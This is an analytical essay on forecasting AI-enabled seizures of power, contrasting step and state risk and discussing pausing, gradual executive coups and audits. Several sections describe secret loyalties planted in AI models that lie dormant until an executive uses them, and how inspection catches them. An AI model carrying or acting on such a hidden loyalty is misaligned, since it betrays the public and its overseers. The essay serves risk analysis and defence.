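When the danger is a seizure of power by people, putting a robot army into service does not cause a coup by itself, because somebody has to order one. But once the army is in service, somebody can give that order, and this may remain true for decades. An event that looks like a step to an engineer worried about accidents can therefore be the start of a state for anyone worried about coups.

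The distinction between state and step risk is about where the danger comes from, whereas the one-shot and hazard models are ways of calculating its size. A hazard model can handle step risk if the hazard is measured per unit of AI progress instead of per unit of time, and a one-shot estimate is good enough for a state that lasts only a few weeks.

### What slowing down does

The economist Li Gan puts both kinds of danger into one formula. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. In words, the model's hazard is

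hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of progress × progress per month) × share of the hazard that safety research has not removed

State hazard is the monthly danger from having a model of a given capability in the world. Step hazard is the danger from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan adds up the hazard over time in the standard way, so a hazard of 0.01 a month comes to 0.12 over twelve months, which gives about an 11% chance of a catastrophe.

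In a simple example, AI has ten levels of capability left to reach. Reaching each level adds 0.01 to the cumulative hazard (step hazard), and each month spent at a level adds 0.002 (state hazard). If every level lasts one month, the steps add 0.10 and the time adds 0.02, for a total of 0.12. If every level lasts three months, the steps still add 0.10 but the time adds 0.06, which raises the probability of a power seizure from 11% to 15%. A complete pause would stop the step hazard while it lasted, but the state hazard would continue.

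In this example, the slower path becomes the safer one if safety research during the extra time removes more than a quarter of the hazard. Gan's general rule is that a month's pause is worthwhile if it removes more hazard than it adds. The hazard removed is the hazard still ahead multiplied by the fraction by which a month of research cuts it, and the hazard added is that of standing still for the month.

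Gan illustrates this with judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects a 75% chance of losing control of AI over an 18-month period of very fast progress. At the start of that period, a month's pause prevents about 0.12 of cumulative hazard and adds about 0.002. From just before month 16, a pause adds more hazard than it prevents, because the existing model is by then dangerous to keep running and there is little hazard left for new knowledge to prevent. If safety research achieved nothing, stretching the same progress over 30 months by limiting research on stronger models would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points.

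These figures illustrate the AI Futures Project's judgements and are not measurements. Gan also assumes that half of the hazard comes from states and half from steps. The result about slowing down further assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) let the hazard depend on speed raised to some power. If the power is one, doubling the speed doubles the hazard rate but halves the time, so the total hazard stays the same. If the power is two, doubling the speed doubles the total hazard. Military automation could well resemble the second case, because inspectors who can thoroughly check one new weapons system each month will miss more if ten arrive together.

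### What carries over to seizures by people

The catastrophe in Gan's model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, so none of its percentages apply to a president or chief executive who wants power. Its distinction between the hazard of taking a step and the hazard of remaining in a state still applies. Each new model a company trains is a step, and an executive might use it to plant a secret loyalty. State hazard builds up every month that one person commands machines that nobody else can overrule.

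The protection in Gan's main scenario applies less well to power seizure. In that scenario, safety research builds a stock of knowledge that lowers every later hazard. But much of that knowledge concerns alignment, and better-aligned AI systems are more useful to someone plotting a seizure because they reliably obey. Tests that can find a secret loyalty would help against both misalignment and power seizure. Laws that divide command of an army would help too, but they are less permanent than knowledge because a determined leader can repeal them.

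Gan's main scenario also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms top human experts. For seizures of power, that point is closer to the start of the danger, so slowing AI development can lower the risk instead of raising it. Suppose legislators and armies need seven years to finish their safeguards. If AI that could decisively help a plotter arrives in two years, the country is exposed for five years, but if it arrives in six, the country is exposed for only one. At a hazard of 2% a year, the slower arrival cuts the risk from 9.5% to 2%.

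Trammell and Aschenbrenner find the same dependence in their more general model. When the hazard depends only on the level of technology, moving through the risky levels faster lowers the total risk, and stopping at one of them forever makes an eventual catastrophe certain. When safeguards improve on their own timetable, faster technological progress can raise the total risk. In their December 2025 abstract, they conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may well be high. That conclusion fits a world where a risky technology already exists, but it gives little reason to hurry toward robot armies before any country has one.

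People also react to policy, unlike asteroids or the AI systems in Gan's model, so announcing a pause or a new law can itself briefly raise the hazard.

The timing of a pause also matters. For many of the cases he models, Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to the capability and then pausing briefly before deploying it in full (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026). This is sensible for a robot army, because it leaves time to test the machines before anyone can use them against the government. But during the pause, the developer's own executives already have the capability and hardly anyone else does. Each month of the pause protects against a president with loyal robots but also prolongs the executives' exclusive access. Giving outsiders access to the same systems during the pause would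 reduce that problem.

### Counting by the century or by the transition

People who study threats to humanity's survival disagree about whether to count risk per century or per transition. The philosopher David Thorstad favours counting it per century. According to *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, he objects to calculations in which a project lowers humanity's total extinction risk over the next billion years by a tiny amount, such as one in a hundred million. A reduction of that size is possible only if humanity has at least a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting a billion years, which requires the risk to be below two in a million per century. Many of the people who make such calculations put this century's risk at 15–20% or higher, about a hundred thousand times that limit.

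The same check is useful for a single country, which has an even chance of going 200 years without an AI-enabled seizure if its hazard averages about 0.35% a year. A forecaster who puts the hazard at 2% a year and still expects the country to avoid a seizure for centuries has to explain what will remove more than four-fifths of that hazard.

The argument for counting risk per transition is that a steady risk per decade can simply reflect uncertainty about when the transition will happen. Suppose a country will hand its army to machines exactly once. The handover carries a 30% risk of a seizure of power, and there is no risk before or after it. Nobody knows when it will happen, but any decade that begins without a handover has a one-in-four chance of including it. The risk of a seizure in each such decade is therefore 7.5%. Compounding that rate over thirty decades gives 90%, although the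 true total can't exceed 30%. In a case like this, people would do better to argue about the 30% and what could lower it.

Nuclear weapons are the best counterexample. Their invention was a transition, but it left a permanent risk that rises and falls with relations between states. Calling a change a transition doesn't show that the risk will be low afterward. It could stay at, say, 1% a century. Defenders of counting per transition can accept this, since their point is about which question to ask, but they still need a separate argument that the danger will fall.

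For AI-enabled seizures, the comparison with nuclear weapons seems the better starting point. Once an army is automated, it will probably stay that way, and each new head of state will inherit command of it. Anyone who treats the handover to machines as a single risky step should therefore be able to name what makes the army safe afterward, such as a division of command that no later leader can undo alone.

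### A sudden military coup

The speed of an event is a poor guide to whether it is a step risk or a state risk. An asteroid impact is the standard example of state risk, and it happens even faster than a military coup, which starts and ends within days. A coup can be a state risk too. A general who commands enough loyal machines could stage one this year, next year or in ten years, and the country is exposed for all of that time.

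The handover to machines can add its own step risk. For a few months the chain of command may be confused, the human units may already be gone, and perhaps nobody has tested what the robots do when a general and a president give conflicting orders. If the handover carries a 3% risk and each year afterward carries 0.5%, the total risk is 3.5% after the first year and 12% after twenty. After about six years, the accumulated annual risk exceeds the handover risk, so a government that prepared carefully for the handover and then relaxed would have dealt with the smaller part of the danger.

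"Attempt" has its ordinary meaning here. The plotters give an order on a day that historians can identify. Only the preparations, which might include years of quietly appointing friendly technicians, lack a clear beginning.

### An executive coup in small steps

No single day marks Venezuela's change from democracy to autocracy. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) makes a distinction that helps describe such cases. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence turning on humanity. An accumulative risk, which Kasirzadeh compares to the slow boiling of a frog, builds up through many less severe disruptions. These wear down a society's ability to recover until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

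An executive coup fits the accumulative pattern because each step weakens the defences against the next one. For example, a president who has replaced the judges has less to fear when dismissing the generals. It fits less well in two other ways. The disruptions Kasirzadeh has in mind, such as misinformation and the loss of privacy, don't need a single actor behind them, whereas one person is behind most of the disruptions in an executive coup. Kasirzadeh's pathway also ends with a triggering event, which a president may never need because the last check can disappear as quietly as the first.

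Accumulative risk is easily confused with cumulative hazard, but it involves damage that adds up along with the time spent exposed, whereas only the time adds up under a constant hazard. Suppose a country has five checks on the president's power, and the president has an even chance of removing one each year and has seized the state once all five are gone. The chance of a seizure is 3% within five years and 62% within ten. A constant hazard that also gave 62% after ten years would give 39% after five.

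Years without a seizure then raise the estimated risk, whereas in the split-population model they lowered it. If there has been no seizure after five years, the chance of one in the next five is 61%, far higher than at the start. That figure is an average over countries that have lost different numbers of checks, which anyone can observe. Counting the remaining checks is much more informative than recording that no seizure has happened, because the chance of losing all of them in the next five years is 3% for a country that has lost none in the first five and 97% for one that has already lost four.

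The calculation leaves out the possibility that checks on power are restored. Courts can regain their independence and voters can remove a leader, as Hungary's did in 2026. People therefore have many chances to intervene against an accumulative risk, though they don't have to act at any particular one.

When a president seizes power gradually, it is unclear when the attempt begins. Suppose 40 out of 100 presidents fill the courts with loyalists, ten of those 40 go on to dissolve the legislature, and eight of those ten keep power. If an attempt begins with the courts, 40% of presidents try and 20% of them succeed. If it begins with the legislature, 10% try and 80% succeed. Either definition gives an 8% chance of a successful seizure, but a forecaster who takes the chance of an attempt from one definition and the chance of success from the other would get 32% or 2%.

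### A loyalty planted once and dormant for years

A secret loyalty has at least two dates, when it is planted and when it is used. Planting it takes an executive a single decision and one training run of a few weeks. The loyalty may then lie dormant in military and government systems until the executive decides to use it. In Forethought's scenario, the head of the government AI project waited in this way.

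A forecaster could date the start of the attempt from the planting of the loyalty or from the first order to the machines. Planting the loyalty is already a serious abuse, but the executive may not have decided to seize power at that point and may never do so. If the attempt starts with the planting, it can last for a decade, and a forecaster who recorded those years as free of attempts would be wrong. If it starts with the first order, most of the preparation is already complete, and the chance of success is very high.

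While the loyalty is dormant, the executive might use it or somebody else might find it, and the outcome depends on which happens first. With a constant yearly rate for each, the chance that the executive uses it first is

rate of use / (rate of use + rate of discovery)

If a secret loyalty is used at a rate of 5% a year and discovered at a rate of 15%, the chance that it is used before it is discovered is 25%. If nobody ever looks, the chance is 100%, given enough time. Doubling the rate of discovery to 30% lowers the chance from 25% to 14%. An inspection before the model enters service that finds half of all secret loyalties would lower it about as much, to 12.5%.

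Inspections before and after deployment have different advantages, however. An inspector who examines a model before deployment can use only the tests that exist at the time, while one who keeps a copy can try each new test as it is developed. But a loyalty found before deployment is easier to deal with, because no army depends on the model yet and engineers can discard it. If each generation of models passes the loyalty to the next, inspectors have more chances to find it, but removing one model won't eliminate it.

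### Safeguards for a moment and for a period

A safeguard against step risk has to be ready before the step. If a robot army's training doesn't settle whose orders it follows in a constitutional crisis, a law passed after the crisis begins will come too late. Once the step is over, the safeguard is no longer needed. This favours a large effort before a deadline, and makes delaying the step valuable when preparations are late.

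Safeguards against state risk have to last as long as the dangerous condition does. Inspectors have to keep their access under governments that dislike them, and a division of command has to survive several changes of leader. Shortening the exposure also helps. The dangerous condition is that one person controls enough of the machines to seize power, so splitting the command ends it as soon as the split takes effect, even if the machines remain.

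Gan describes an AI Futures Project plan that treats the danger almost entirely as a rate. Outside assessors would hold each frontier company to a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. But a low monthly limit doesn't guarantee a low total. Three companies that stayed exactly at a hazard of 0.01 a month would together produce a 30% risk in a year. In Gan's scenario, a combined ceiling of 0.049 a month over 30 months guarantees only that the total stays below about 77%, although the simulated risk is far lower. A limit on total risk over the whole period would guard better against state risk.

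Such limits also depend on assessors being able to estimate the hazard. This is hard even for a misbehaving AI system, which they can test, and harder for a seizure by people, because they would have to judge whether a chief executive is willing to attempt one. They could more easily report on people's ability to seize power, for example on whether any one person can change a model's training without a colleague's approval.

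In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. An audit is most useful against step risk if the company can't deploy a model until it passes. An annual audit of a company's controls would do more against state risk, but an executive could still order an unrecorded training run in the months between visits.

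Embedded evaluators suit state risk better because they stay inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto a report. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, each working within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. A delay of a few weeks matters little when the danger builds up over years, but it could matter a great deal if the evaluators have found a secret loyalty in a model about to be delivered to the armed forces.

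All of these arrangements cover companies. They could make it harder for an executive to build a secret loyalty into an AI system, and they might reveal who has exclusive access to the strongest systems. But a president who openly asks for obedient military AI and removes one check on presidential power each year would act mostly in ministries, courts and barracks, where none of these auditors and evaluators work.
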